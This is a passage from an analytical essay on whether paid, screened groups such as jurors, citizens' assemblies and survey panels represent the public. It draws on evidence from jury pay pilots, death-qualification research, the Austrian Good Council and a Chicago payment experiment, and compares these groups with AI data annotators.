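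In March 2022 San Francisco began a programme called Be The Jury to help people who could not otherwise afford to serve. It raised the fee from $15 to $100 a day for some jurors in criminal trials, and 495 people took part in its first year. Their median household income was $38,000, compared with $121,826 for the area, according to *Be The Jury* (2023), from the San Francisco Treasurer's Financial Justice Project. Sixty per cent identified as people of colour, roughly in line with the city's population, and 84 per cent said they could not have served without the money.

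The eligibility rules make these figures weaker evidence than they look. Jurors qualified only if their household income was below 80 per cent of the area median, which in 2021 meant $74,600 for a single person, according to Law360. They also had to be unemployed, self-employed or without full jury pay from an employer. A programme that admits only people on low and moderate incomes will report a low median income whatever effect it has. The 84 per cent figure has a similar problem. The city offered the money to people who would otherwise have faced financial hardship, so it is perhaps more surprising that about one in six participants did not say it had made the difference.

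The evaluation also had no control group. San Francisco could have offered the money in randomly chosen trials and compared the jurors in those trials with jurors in the rest. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many participants would have found a way to serve anyway. Still, several hundred people said they could not have afforded to serve without the money, and the programme probably helped many of them. By May 2025, more than 4,000 people had taken part, according to the San Francisco Treasurer's *San Francisco’s Be The Jury Program Celebrates Three Years and 4,000 Participants* (2025).

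Raising the fee for everyone has produced less encouraging results. Washington State tested an increase from $10 to $60 a day at three sites and found no change in the demographic make-up of its jurors. But only about one in twelve people who had not responded to a summons knew the fee had gone up, so the trial provides little evidence of what they would have done if they had known.

*Increasing the Incentive to Serve* studied four large Texas counties where juror pay rose from as little as $6 a day to $40. The share of summoned people who were available to serve was higher in the years after the increase, but it had already been rising, and the researchers found little evidence that the extra pay was responsible. They also found no sign that people became less willing to respond as inflation reduced the value of a fixed fee, which they would have expected if pay mattered much.

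One possible reason is that the increase did little for people deciding whether to turn up. In 2021, jurors in Harris County, Texas, still received only $6 for their first day and $40 for each day after that. Many people who answer a summons are never chosen for a trial and go home after a day, so they received only the $6. When consultants surveyed Harris County residents, 82 per cent of Hispanic and 74 per cent of African American participants said that $40 on the first day would make them more likely to respond. People often overestimate how much an offer would sway them, but the survey did ask about the first-day payment, which is the one that someone opening a summons would expect to receive.

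The results from San Francisco and Texas are compatible because pay could affect two different decisions. People who receive a summons decide whether to turn up, and many who ignore it may be put off by the inconvenience or may give it no thought. People already in the courtroom, facing a four-week trial, decide whether to tell the judge they cannot afford to stay. San Francisco aimed its money at the second decision, where an extra $85 a day matters most. The Texas researchers recommended studying pay increases targeted at people on low incomes.

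California planned a two-year pilot that could have settled some of this. Under a 2022 law known as AB 1981, seven county courts began paying jurors $100 a day in September 2024. The payments started on the second day of service (Judicial Council of California, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024), so the pilot was better suited to testing whether people could afford to stay than whether they would turn up. After about eight months, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed ending it to save $27.5 million (CalMatters, 2025). Alameda County's court returned to $15 a day on 5 June 2025. Hamilton, Novitt and colleagues had to base their evaluation, *Juror Compensation Effects on Diversity and Participation* (2026), on the limited data collected by then.

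Washington State ran another pilot in Pierce County, where jurors received $100 a day instead of $10 from October 2024 until the spring of 2025. Juror pay in the state had not changed since 1959, KNKX (2024) reported, and $10 then bought about as much as $108 in 2024, so the pilot roughly restored the fee's original value. According to Pierce County Superior Court's *Pierce County Juror Pay Pilot Program* (2025), state researchers would compare thousands of jurors' demographic survey answers with those from earlier years. This design would show any change over time, but it would be hard to attribute that change to pay without also comparing similar courts that kept the old fee.

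Other states have acted without waiting for better evidence. Hawaii raised its fee from $30 to $50 a day in 2026, its first increase in nearly 40 years, according to Big Island Now's *Jury compensation in Hawai‘i increased for the first time* (2026). Illinois passed a law requiring employers to pay staff on jury duty, as Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs new laws requiring businesses to accept cash* (2026) reported. Employer pay can replace a juror's whole wage, but it doesn't help people who are unemployed or self-employed, including most people who label data for online platforms.

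### A representative pool, but not a representative jury

Under the Sixth Amendment, US courts must draw jurors from a fair cross-section of the community. This rule applies only to the pool, so the jury that hears a case does not have to resemble the public.

The Supreme Court explained the rule in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975). Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had volunteered in writing. Women made up 53 per cent of those eligible to serve in Billy Taylor's district but no more than a tenth of those on the list from which the court drew names. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, even though he was a man, because every defendant is entitled to a jury pool from which the state has not excluded a large part of the community. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), it held that a defendant must show that the underrepresented group is distinctive, that its share of the pool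 is not fair and reasonable given its share of the community, and that the selection system causes the shortfall.

The last requirement still allows many people to be left out. In *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010), the Supreme Court said it had never clearly established that excusing people for hardship could violate the rule. A court may therefore excuse most of its poorest jurors because they cannot afford to serve, without necessarily breaking the law.

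One practical reason for applying the rule to the pool is that twelve people are too few to mirror a population reliably. In Harris County, 22 per cent of adults eligible to serve were African American. If a court drew twelve eligible adults at random, the chance of a jury with no African Americans would be 0.78¹², or about 5 per cent. Such juries can result from a fair draw, but they are more common when the pool underrepresents a group. African Americans made up only 16 per cent of the people who appeared after a summons between 2018 and 2020, which raises the chance to 0.84¹², or about 12 per cent. Hispanic residents were 29 per cent of eligible adults and 19 per cent of those who appeared, so the chance of a jury with no Hispanic members rises from under 2 per cent to about 8 per cent.

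The response rate in Harris County was only about 20 per cent, so most of the people picked by lot never appeared. Other courts do better, but in surveys by the National Center for State Courts, the average rate at which people failed to respond or turn up rose from 9 per cent in 2007 to 16 per cent in 2022. Although a summons is a legal order, the people who obey it in places like Harris County are partly self-selected, as annotators are.

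### How courts screen jurors

After drawing the pool, a court questions its members and removes some of them. Either side may challenge a juror for cause by arguing that she cannot judge the case fairly, for instance because she is the defendant's cousin or has already made up her mind. Each side can make any number of these challenges, but the judge must agree to each one. In most courts, each side can also use a limited number of peremptory challenges to remove jurors without giving a reason. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), prosecutors have not been allowed to use peremptory challenges to exclude people because of their race.

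In the San Diego trial, the 108 people in the pool filled in a 75-question survey and then answered the judge's questions. Amos, who is Black, had written that she was terrified for her brother when police caught him in an abandoned factory as a boy. The judge asked her whether the court had treated him fairly, and she replied that maybe it had, since he did not have to serve time. "I guess my answer was acceptable," she writes. About a dozen others said they doubted that a person of colour could get a fair hearing, and the woman next to Amos whispered that some of them just wanted to go home. In both cases, people could guess which answer would probably keep them on the jury and which would probably get them sent away.

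It is not obvious which potential jurors such questions should screen out. Someone who would convict any defendant the police arrest cannot do a juror's job. Someone who distrusts the police because of what happened to her family may be biased, or may know something about policing that the rest of the jury does not. A judge who removes her for bias also makes the jury less like the community.

### Death-qualified juries

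This conflict is sharpest in trials where the prosecution seeks the death penalty. The same jury normally decides whether the defendant is guilty and, if so, whether to sentence him to death. Before the trial, the judge removes people who oppose the death penalty so firmly that they could not consider imposing it. Lawyers call the resulting jury death-qualified. Since *Morgan v. Illinois* (1992), defendants have also been able to have people removed who would impose death automatically after a conviction.

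The Supreme Court had already limited this screening in *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), where the prosecution had removed nearly half the jury pool for having doubts about the death penalty. The court ruled that general objections were not enough to exclude someone. It said that a jury choosing between life and death should express the conscience of the community, which a jury without any doubters could not do. *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985) later made removal easier by allowing it whenever a juror's views would "prevent or substantially impair" the performance of her duties.

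Many of the people removed say they could decide fairly whether the defendant committed the crime. They lose their vote on guilt only because they would not carry out a task that might come later. Defendants complained that this left them with juries unusually ready to convict, and psychologists tested the claim.

Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Phoebe Ellsworth (1984) showed 288 adults in California a two-and-a-half-hour video re-enacting a murder trial. All of them had said they could judge guilt fairly, but 30 would never vote for the death penalty, which would have excluded them from a real capital jury. Before any discussion, 53 per cent of those 30 voted to convict the defendant of murder or manslaughter, compared with 78 per cent of the others. Because the group of 30 was so small, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 25 points.

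The researchers then had the participants deliberate in groups. Some groups contained only death-qualified people, and others included a few of the opponents. Members of the mixed groups were more critical of the witnesses and remembered the evidence better. So leaving out the opponents seems to have affected how the others discussed the case, as well as removing some votes for acquittal.

In related experiments, Thompson, Cowan, Ellsworth and Joan Harrington (1984) looked for the cause. Death-qualified people were more inclined to believe a police officer whose testimony conflicted with the defendant's. They also said that they would feel less regret about convicting an innocent person, and more about acquitting a guilty one. The effect of regret can be made precise. Suppose a juror thinks there is a probability p that the defendant is guilty, would feel regret C after convicting an innocent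 person and would feel regret A after acquitting a guilty one. She minimises her expected regret by convicting only if

pA > (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p > C / (A + C).

A juror who would regret a wrongful conviction nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of guilt to convict. If she would regret it only four times as much, 80 per cent is enough. Two jurors could therefore agree about all the evidence and still vote differently, each believing she was applying the standard of reasonable doubt.

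The effect of the screening on a real jury depends on how many people it removes. In a survey of eligible jurors in Alameda County, California, Fitzgerald and Ellsworth (1984) found that about 17 per cent would never vote for death but said they could be fair about guilt. The share was higher among Black people, at about a quarter, and among women. Combining the 17 per cent figure with the results of the video experiment gives a rough estimate that 74 per cent of an unscreened pool would vote to convict at the start, compared with 78 per cent after screening.

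That small difference has a larger effect in a group of twelve. The chance that a randomly drawn jury begins with at least four votes for acquittal would fall from about 39 per cent to 26 per cent. Four jurors who agree are much better able to resist the majority than one or two, so a modest tilt in the pool could change the outcome of close cases. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate relies on a single mock trial and a very small group of opponents.

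The Supreme Court considered the evidence in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). An Arkansas judge had removed eight people from the pool for Ardia McCree's murder trial because they could not vote for death under any circumstances. The jury convicted McCree but sentenced him to life imprisonment, so he challenged only the guilty verdict. The Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, doubted the research. The participants in the newer studies were not sworn jurors deciding a real person's fate, most of the studies did not include deliberation, and none could show how often an excluded juror would have changed a verdict. Only one had separated people who could judge guilt fairly from those who would refuse to convict anyone who might then be executed. He then assumed for the sake of argument that the studies were right and that death-qualified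 juries were somewhat more likely to convict, and held that the Constitution still allowed them.

Rehnquist wrote that the fair cross-section rule covered the jury pool and not the jury itself. Even if it had covered the jury, he argued, people who share an attitude that would prevent them from doing part of a juror's work are not a distinctive group in the way that women or Black people are. They can set their beliefs aside and serve, but a woman cannot set aside her sex. McCree accepted that each of his jurors was impartial, and Rehnquist pointed out that nobody would have called the same twelve people biased if they had been chosen by chance, without screening. He also thought the state had good reasons to use one jury for both decisions, since a second jury would have to hear much of the evidence again.

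Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, replied that the studies all reached similar conclusions and that the state had no comparable research to support its position. He argued that the screening gave prosecutors an advantage in the cases where a mistake could do the most harm. The state could avoid this by using a separate jury for the sentence, or by seating a few spare jurors to replace the opponents of the death penalty after the verdict on guilt. Either would cost money, but Marshall did not think saving it justified the risk of a wrongful conviction.

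Rehnquist's argument about chance is weaker than his argument about duty. A player can be dealt the same four aces from a fair deck or a stacked one, but only stacking the deck is cheating. Before the trial, the odds matter to a defendant, and the screening changes them. The argument about duty is harder to answer when applied to the sentence, because a juror who refuses to consider a penalty the law provides is declining part of the job, much as an annotator would be if she refused to read anything about politics. But this gives the state no reason to exclude her from a decision she can make fairly. OpenAI's agreement screen in 2022 raised the same problem, because candidates who differed from the researchers about offensive passages could lose their say on every other subject too.

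### What annotators share with jurors

Jurors and annotators both work for pay, follow instructions and go through screening, so none of these facts on its own disqualifies annotators from representing the public. The differences lie in who controls each step:

| | Jurors in a US criminal trial | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | The court draws names by lot from public lists, and those called have a legal duty to respond | People apply to a vendor or an online platform |
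| **Screening** | A judge decides in court, with both sides able to object | The company or its vendor decides, usually in private |
| **Pay** | A fee set by law, the same for any verdict | A wage or fee set by the vendor, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy |
| **Independence** | Private deliberation, no punishment for the verdict and no contract to renew | Reviewers can correct the work, and future work may depend on scores |
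| **Force of the answer** | An acquittal is final, and a conviction stands unless a judge finds a legal fault | The company can discard or reweight the answers |

The jury also has public authorisation, which a company's own lottery would lack. Legislatures and constitutions established the jury, and voters can press for changes to its rules. A juror does not have to explain her vote to the public, but the judge instructs her in open court, and a higher court can review those instructions.

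A company could copy some of these protections fairly easily. It could pay a flat fee for a single batch of work, promise not to score anyone's answers to contested questions, and keep the reviewers out until the work was finished. The screening would be harder to copy. Prosecutors and defence lawyers watch each other because they want opposite things from a jury, whereas nobody with an opposing interest is present when a vendor rejects a candidate. A company could invite a consumer group or a critic to examine and challenge the rejections, but it would still be choosing who challenged it.

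Jurors can also block a decision, which annotators can't. US juries must be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime, so the other jurors have to persuade a lone dissenter or accept that they have no verdict. Annotators usually work alone, so if six in ten prefer the warm reply for the panicking presenter, they never have to hear what the other four disliked about it. Unanimity would be a poor rule for chatbots, however, because a court with a divided jury can declare a mistrial, but a chatbot has to give the presenter some kind of answer.

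Annotators' decisions also reach further than jurors' decisions. A jury that acquits one shoplifter does not bind later juries, which may convict on similar evidence. When annotators choose between two replies, the company uses their choices to train a model that will answer millions of strangers. Even if annotators had every protection that jurors have, they would be helping to make a general rule, and the public has given juries the right to decide only the case in front of them.

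## Stipends in citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies consider general policy, such as how a country should cut its emissions or whether it should change its abortion law, whereas juries decide single cases. Organisers choose members by lot, let them question experts and debate, and ask them for recommendations. Many also pay members a flat stipend for taking part, whatever they decide. Of the older institutions that pay ordinary people to judge, assemblies come closest to what advocates of representative annotation want, because their members help make rules for everyone else.

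### Two lotteries, with volunteers in between

Joining a citizens' assembly is voluntary, unlike jury service, so organisers usually hold two lotteries. Brett Hennig, a co-founder of the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for assemblies, describes the procedure in a panel discussion, *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023). The organisers first invite perhaps 10,000 randomly chosen people. Those who accept form a pool, which typically contains far too many highly educated people. The organisers then use stratified selection, drawing members from the pool at random within quotas that match the population's mix of ages, regions, education levels and so on.

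People select themselves between the two lotteries, when they decide whether to accept the invitation. Quotas can correct for this only on traits that the organisers ask about and for which they know the population's figures. Suppose that half of all people without a degree trust the government, and that 9 per cent of those who trust it accept the invitation but only 1 per cent of those who do not. If the organisers reserve 30 places for people without degrees, about 27 will go to people who trust the government, whereas a representative group would have 15.

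Without quotas, an assembly can fail to match the population even on visible traits. Lisbon's Citizens' Assembly did not stratify its selection, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)* found that its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education than the city's residents, much like elected politicians.

### What members receive

Ancient Athens paid citizens for political work so that poverty would not keep them out. Carson and Dienel (2020), in *Financial Compensation for Citizens in Mini-Publics*, report that some decisions of the Athenian assembly required at least 6,000 voters, and that latecomers lost money. Athenians also received an allowance for going to the theatre, which counted as political education. The assembly was an open meeting, but lotteries filled other bodies, including the Council of 500, which set the assembly's agenda,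 and the large panels that judged court cases. Citizens volunteered for both lotteries, as the political theorist Daniela Cammack explains in a symposium that Mansbridge introduces, so the Athenians had self-selection too. They also excluded women and slaves.

The organisers who revived sortition in the 1970s disagreed about how to pay members. In the United States, Ned Crosby gave the members of his citizens' juries a fixed daily sum, which has since grown to about $150. In Germany, Peter Dienel tried to replace the lost earnings of each member of his "planning cells". This meant that members had to prove their salaries, and a surgeon received more than a cleaner for the same work. Dienel's team eventually settled on a basic rate for everyone and negotiated with some high earners.

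Carson and Dienel give the rates organisers paid in 2020. The British figures come from the standards of Involve, an organisation that promotes public participation.

| Place | Stipend | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$100 to A$120 a day (about €70), paid after the final session | Meals, and sometimes travel |
| Germany | €60 a day | Paid leave from work in some states |
| Britain | At least £50 a day, and normally £75 | Travel, accommodation, meals and often the cost of care |
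| Toronto (the organiser MASS LBP) | None | Expenses such as travel and childcare |
| Japan | None | |

The German leave comes from laws that let employees take up to five paid days a year for education. Fourteen of the sixteen states have such a law, and eight of those had accepted planning cells as a valid use of the leave. In Toronto, MASS LBP regards taking part as a citizen's duty. Japan's version of the planning cell lasts a day and a half, compared with four days in Germany, so people lose less income by going unpaid. Japanese participants rate the experience as highly as Germans do, but these ratings exclude people who stayed away for lack of money.

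The first of Carson and Dienel's two arguments for a stipend is that people on low incomes often cannot afford to serve unpaid, an argument familiar from juries. A stipend helps them only if they keep the money, and Involve warns that British welfare rules do not make clear whether a stipend will reduce someone's benefits.

The second argument is that payment marks the role as public work. People in a market economy take paid work seriously. Carson and Dienel think the offer matters most when someone first opens the invitation and wonders what the organisers want. She can infer from it that her job will be to look for the common good, because nobody would pay her to defend her own interests. The Sortition Foundation asks recipients on the envelope whether they would like to earn £600 and serve the public. Involve, by contrast, calls the payment a gift.

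This argument depends on who pays. A stipend from a ministry suggests that the state wants a citizen's help, whereas a fee from a data vendor suggests that a company has hired her. Payment also doesn't determine whom members think they are working for. France gave the 150 members of its climate convention a daily allowance, but only 22 said they spoke for the public, according to the legal scholar Ethan Leib in the same symposium. Another 25 said they spoke for people like themselves, 24 for a cause, and about a third only for themselves. Leib suggests that assembly members should take an oath, as jurors do.

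### The Good Council

In January 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes, announced that a group of strangers would decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. They would also discuss how Austria distributes its wealth. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) describes how the organisers chose the 50 members of the group, named the Good Council for Redistribution. The members met in Salzburg over six weekends and received €1,200 per weekend. Austria's government-run Climate Council had paid its members €100 per weekend. The Good Council's organisers also provided interpreters and childcare.

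Of the 10,000 randomly chosen residents who received a letter, 1,424 (14.2 per cent) registered. Organisers normally expect about 5 per cent. The stipend may explain part of the difference, but the letter also offered a say over €25 million, and the story made news around the world. These causes cannot be separated because everyone received the same offer.

Even with a stipend of €1,200 a weekend, the volunteers were far from typical of the population. The acceptance rates below are estimated from Haselmayer's figures, assuming that the 10,000 people invited matched the population.

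| Group | Estimated share who accepted | Volunteers | Places the group should have | Volunteers' chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory schooling only | 5% | 126 | 12 | 10% |
| University degree | 32% | 502 | 8 | 2% |
| Poorest quarter | 9% | 212 | 13 | 6% |
| Richest quarter | 20% | 498 | 13 | 3% |
| Thought Austria's distribution of wealth fair | 8% | 191 | 12 | 6% |
| Thought it unfair | 16% | 1,231 | 38 | 3% |

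The second lottery corrected these differences. An algorithm called LEXIMIN searched for groups of 50 that met quotas on nine traits while keeping volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allowed, and the organisers then drew one of those groups at random. The council differed from the population by an average of only 1.5 percentage points across 35 categories. But only one in twenty of the invited people with the least schooling had accepted, so the council members from that group may have had different views from the rest of it.

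Haselmayer surveyed members, substitutes and some of the unselected volunteers just before the first meeting. Nearly all said the topic interested them. Only 42 per cent of members said the money was important to them, though people tend to play down money as a motive. Money mattered more to groups that assemblies usually struggle to attract. Just 8 per cent of unemployed respondents said fair pay did not matter at all, compared with 22 per cent of those in work and 34 per cent of pensioners. People with little interest in politics also cared more about it. These answers suggest that a good stipend helps to recruit such people, but they come only from people who had volunteered, so they cannot show how many more would have stayed away if the stipend had been €100.

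### What taking part changed

*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) used the second lottery as an experiment. Chance decided which volunteers won a place, so comparing members with unselected volunteers, after adjusting for the quotas, shows the effect of taking part. Comparing unselected volunteers with a separate sample of about 1,000 residents shows how unusual the volunteers were to begin with. The main analysis covered 38 members and about 200 unselected volunteers.

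Members learned a good deal. Just over 40 per cent placed the richest 1 per cent's share of Austrian wealth in the range the researchers counted as correct, 40 to 49 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of volunteers who were not selected. Some of this difference may reflect which experts members heard, since another estimate in the same study is nearer 30 per cent. Members were still better informed eight months later. They did not become more confident that they understood politics or could influence it.

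They also came to agree with one another. By the end, 87 per cent favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first €1 million, and 77 per cent favoured the same exemption for an inheritance tax. The €1 million exemption had already appeared on the council's homepage, and an activist for wealth taxes was paying for the meetings. The agreement may show that people can settle a complicated question given time and information, but Disslbacher and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effects of information, discussion and persuasion.

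Taking part did not change members' overall support for taxing wealth and inheritance, which was high from the start. On a scale from 0 (supporting neither tax) to 1 (supporting both), volunteers who were not selected averaged 0.93 and the general population 0.76. Adjusting for the quota traits, which included whether people thought wealth was fairly distributed, reduced the gap to about 0.11. The volunteers had also been more active in politics than the general population. So although the council closely matched Austria's population in age, income and education, it was still more favourable to redistribution.

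An AI company that recruited a demographically balanced panel to judge its chatbot could have the same problem. People who volunteer to spend weekends discussing AI probably have stronger views about it than their neighbours, and quotas for age and sex would not reveal this.

### Changing the letter

Better-worded invitations might bring in different people at almost no cost. In *Representative Personalities*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues tested three letters on 14,999 Austrians whom the government was inviting to one-day assemblies in autumn 2023 on lessons from the pandemic. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions, and a second asked for personal experiences. The third, labelled "Voice", stressed that people see things differently and that the organisers wanted to hear from those who are seldom heard.

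The Voice letter raised acceptance by about 17 per cent compared with the standard letter. It also attracted people with a slightly weaker sense of control over their own lives (locus of control). On a five-point scale, people who came to the assemblies averaged 3.95 and Austrians in a comparison survey averaged 3.50. Those who had received the Voice letter scored about 0.13 lower than those sent the standard one, so the letter closed less than a third of the gap. Organisers could not easily have set a quota for this trait.

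The letter did less to balance the pool by education. Bechtold and colleagues conclude that it put off people without the Matura, the school-leaving exam that leads to university. They seem to have misread their results, because the figures fit the overall effect only if the comparison group is everyone who received the standard letter, including people with the Matura. If so, the Voice letter raised acceptance in both groups, but more among people with the Matura, so it would have skewed the pool slightly further towards them.

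### Paying for blood samples in Chicago

Neither Austrian study varied the pay. The clearest test of whether money makes volunteers more representative comes from medical research. In the winter of 2020–21, Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (2023), in *Representation and Hesitancy in Population Health Research*, sent blood-sample kits to 882 randomly chosen addresses in Chicago to test for COVID-19 antibodies. They offered each household $0, $100 or $500, at random, and said in advance that participants would not learn their results, so the money was the only personal benefit.

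| Offer | All households | Poorer neighbourhoods | Richer neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6% | 2% | 10% |
| $100 | 17% | 8% | 24% |
| $500 | 29% | 27% | 32% |

The gap in participation between richer and poorer neighbourhoods doubled, from about 8 percentage points to 16, when the offer rose from nothing to $100. At $500 it almost disappeared, and the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. The $100 offer still made the sample more representative in this respect. Participation in poorer neighbourhoods roughly quadrupled, and their share of participants rose from 13 to 22 per cent, although they made up 46 per cent of the households invited.

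Households may fail to take part because they never open the package or because they open it and decline. Dutz and colleagues separate the two by assuming that everyone who opened it would accept $500. In poorer neighbourhoods, 27 per cent took part at that price, so 27 per cent must have opened the package. If only 8 per cent took part at $100, the share of openers who declined was

1 − 8/27 ≈ 70 per cent.

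In richer neighbourhoods the same calculation gives 1 − 24/32, or 25 per cent. The researchers reached the two kinds of neighbourhood about equally well, but people in the poorer ones wanted more money to agree. The assumption is generous, since some people would refuse to give blood to strangers at any price. But the difference in reluctance remains even if up to a quarter of the people who opened the package would have turned down $500.

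This is good evidence that low payments can leave poorer people out and that a high enough payment can bring them in. But it was only a pilot study, and it measured the wealth of neighbourhoods, not of participants. Assemblies also require far more of people than the few drops of blood the study required. Someone who works on Sundays or looks after a sick parent may be unable to give up six weekends even for a large sum. Sonia Bussu, a political scientist in the discussion with Hennig and colleagues, adds that people who distrust public institutions may throw the letter away unread, and that some of the most marginalised, such as homeless people, may never receive one.

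A more basic difference is that people's reasons for taking part can affect their political judgments, whereas a donor's reasons for sending a blood sample don't change the antibodies in it. Someone who joins an assembly mainly for the money may think just as hard as an enthusiast, or may agree to whatever ends the meeting soonest. She may also feel some loyalty to a generous host. Paying more could therefore improve the mix of participants but also affect what they say, and the Chicago study could not detect the second effect.

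The antibodies also existed before the researchers tested for them, whereas opinions on an inheritance tax may form during the assembly, as the Good Council's did. After six weekends with experts, a representative group no longer has typical opinions, so its views don't show what the public thinks in the way that a representative blood sample shows how common the antibodies are in the city.

### Whether a lottery can confer authority

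Guerrero (2025) argues in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* that randomly selected legislators would weaken wealthy elites' hold on government. In his design, as described in Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, the United States would have twenty legislatures of 450 people, each responsible for one policy area, such as water. Each year, a lottery would choose 3,000 new legislators for three-year terms. Members would have time to study their subject because they would not need to raise money or campaign. Over the years, they would come to resemble the country. The reviewer admired the detail but did not find the case convincing.

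Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, also wants assemblies chosen by lot to make laws, with petitions and referendums so that everyone else can act too. In Mansbridge's symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, the political scientist Christopher Achen objected that assemblies are highly unrepresentative. More than 90 per cent of people refused invitations in Canada and the Netherlands, and graduates had more than double their proportionate share of seats. He thought only the police or very large sums of money could fix this. Landemore replied that stipends, childcare and quotas already help a great deal, and that elected parliaments resemble the public far less. The Good Council supports parts of both arguments. Its quotas produced a close demographic match, but about 86 per cent of those invited did not register despite the large stipend, and those who registered leaned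 towards redistribution.

Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, make an objection that would apply even to a perfect sample. They argue that when an assembly and an elected parliament disagree, either parliament prevails and the assembly is only an adviser, or the assembly prevails and a few people whom nobody chose overrule the representatives whom the majority elected. Voters gave the assembly's members no mandate and cannot remove them at the next election, so the public can only defer to them blindly. Giving everyone an equal chance of selection does not solve this, because a fair chance of ruling others does not give the losers a reason to obey the winners.

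Members who resemble the public may still not decide as the public would, because assemblies are supposed to change their members' minds, as Lafont and Urbinati point out. The Good Council's members ended up far better informed about wealth than the general population, and most had come to favour the same wealth tax. This may have improved their advice, but it gave Austrians who had not attended less reason to think that the members would decide as they themselves would.

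Guerrero, who defends sortition, argues on the Free Range Podcast that voters know too little to hold politicians meaningfully accountable. This is a fair criticism of elections, but it does not show that a lottery gives anybody authority. Voters also have at least a weak power to dismiss an elected representative, which they lack over someone chosen by lot.

Leib looks for accountability in the institutions around an assembly. Courts could stop an assembly from violating people's rights, much as judges oversee juries. That would limit the damage a bad assembly could do, but the public still couldn't hold it accountable for an unpopular decision that was within the law. Cammack replies that Athenians routinely described councils and judges chosen by lot as acting "on behalf of" the whole city, so the idea that people chosen this way can act for the public is at least not a modern confusion.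 But the Athenian council worked under an assembly that any citizen could attend, which let the public overrule it directly.

Landemore's own answer seems to me the strongest. She says her system as a whole needs moments when everyone votes in a referendum. But the authority would then come from the vote, and the assembly chosen by lottery would contribute a proposal that deserves serious attention. This is close to what Lafont wants. She and Urbinati would have assemblies review proposals from citizens' groups and send the best either to a referendum or to parliament, which would have to discuss them.

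Samuel Bagg, another participant in the discussion with Hennig and colleagues, suggests a more modest use of lotteries, in which randomly chosen citizens carry out limited oversight tasks. A powerful company can court a politician for years, but it cannot know in advance whom a lottery will pick, so he thinks these citizens can obstruct corruption even if the group is too small to represent the country. He warns that powerful interests would still try to influence the people chosen, and might find them easier to sway than politicians with parties behind them.

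Most assemblies only advise. Achen counts 50 proposals from the Irish assemblies besides those on marriage, abortion and blasphemy, and says none had become law. Landemore cites an OECD study of 55 assemblies and similar bodies, in which public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations 81 per cent of the time. An authority can accept a recommendation without passing a law, so both claims may be true.

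The Good Council had more power over its money than most assemblies have over the questions they consider. Engelhorn put the €25 million in a legally binding trust before the members met, and ruled out only a few uses, such as funding political parties or profit-making businesses. She met both of Coyne's conditions, a representative group and consent to be bound by it. She needed no public mandate because the money was hers to give away. The members' views on a wealth tax bound nobody, since Engelhorn had no power over Austrian taxes to give them. An AI company could similarly bind itself to a panel's rules for its chatbot, but it could give the panel only the authority it has as the chatbot's owner.

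### How the public reacts to an assembly's members

If resembling the population gave an assembly legitimacy in the public's eyes, people should be more willing to accept its proposals after learning that its members are typical, and less willing after learning that they are not. Political scientists tested this in 2022, during a 60-member climate assembly held by Luxembourg's government. They randomly assigned about 2,250 residents to seven groups. One group read only a short description of the assembly. Each of the others also read one true fact about its members, for example that 43 per cent found politics very interesting, compared with 24 per cent of the population. Other facts showed that graduates, government supporters and people who put the environment before jobs were overrepresented. The only fact that showed a match was that Luxembourg nationals made up 53 per cent of both the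 assembly and the population.

All the respondents then rated how likely they were to accept such an assembly's recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 10. The facts made little difference. Those who had read no fact averaged 6.2, those who had read about the match averaged 6.3, and none of the six groups differed from the no-fact group by more than chance could explain.

The researchers found more effects when they divided people by their earlier opinions. Among people who had been doubtful or undecided about the assembly, learning of the match raised the average from 5.9 to 6.4. Three of the unflattering facts lowered acceptance among those who had supported it. Four of the twelve comparisons therefore showed clear effects, when chance alone would normally produce fewer than one. But each effect was only moderately strong, and another study might not find the same four.

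People did not become more accepting when they learned that the assembly fairly represented their own group. Acceptance fell most, by nearly a full point, among highly educated respondents who learned that less educated people had too few seats. They apparently objected to unfairness towards others.

These answers measure whether people would go along with an assembly, which is what Abiri means by legitimacy, and not whether it had a right to decide. Respondents also answered before the assembly had recommended anything, so they knew roughly who its members were but not how its proposals would affect them. A driver who does not mind an assembly full of graduates may feel differently when it proposes a tax on petrol.

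## Paid survey panels and the PRISM dataset

A survey panel asks people what they already think, usually in a few minutes and for a small payment, while a citizens' assembly gives a much smaller group several weekends to form a view. Panel members work alone at a screen, as annotators do, so an AI company could copy a panel more easily than a jury or an assembly.

### How pollsters build a panel

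A probability panel starts from a list that covers almost everyone, such as a country's postal addresses. Pollsters draw addresses at random and invite the residents to join. Random selection lets them estimate the likely error. For a simple random sample of 1,000, a result of 50 per cent will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure. But many people decline the invitation, so even a probability panel is partly self-selected.

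An opt-in panel consists of people who chose to sign up, perhaps after seeing an advertisement for paid surveys. It is cheaper and faster to run, but nobody knows what chance each member of the public had of joining, and a bigger sample does not solve this. If people who sign up like chatbots more than the rest of the public does, surveying 10,000 of them instead of 1,000 measures their views more precisely but still overstates how much the public likes chatbots.

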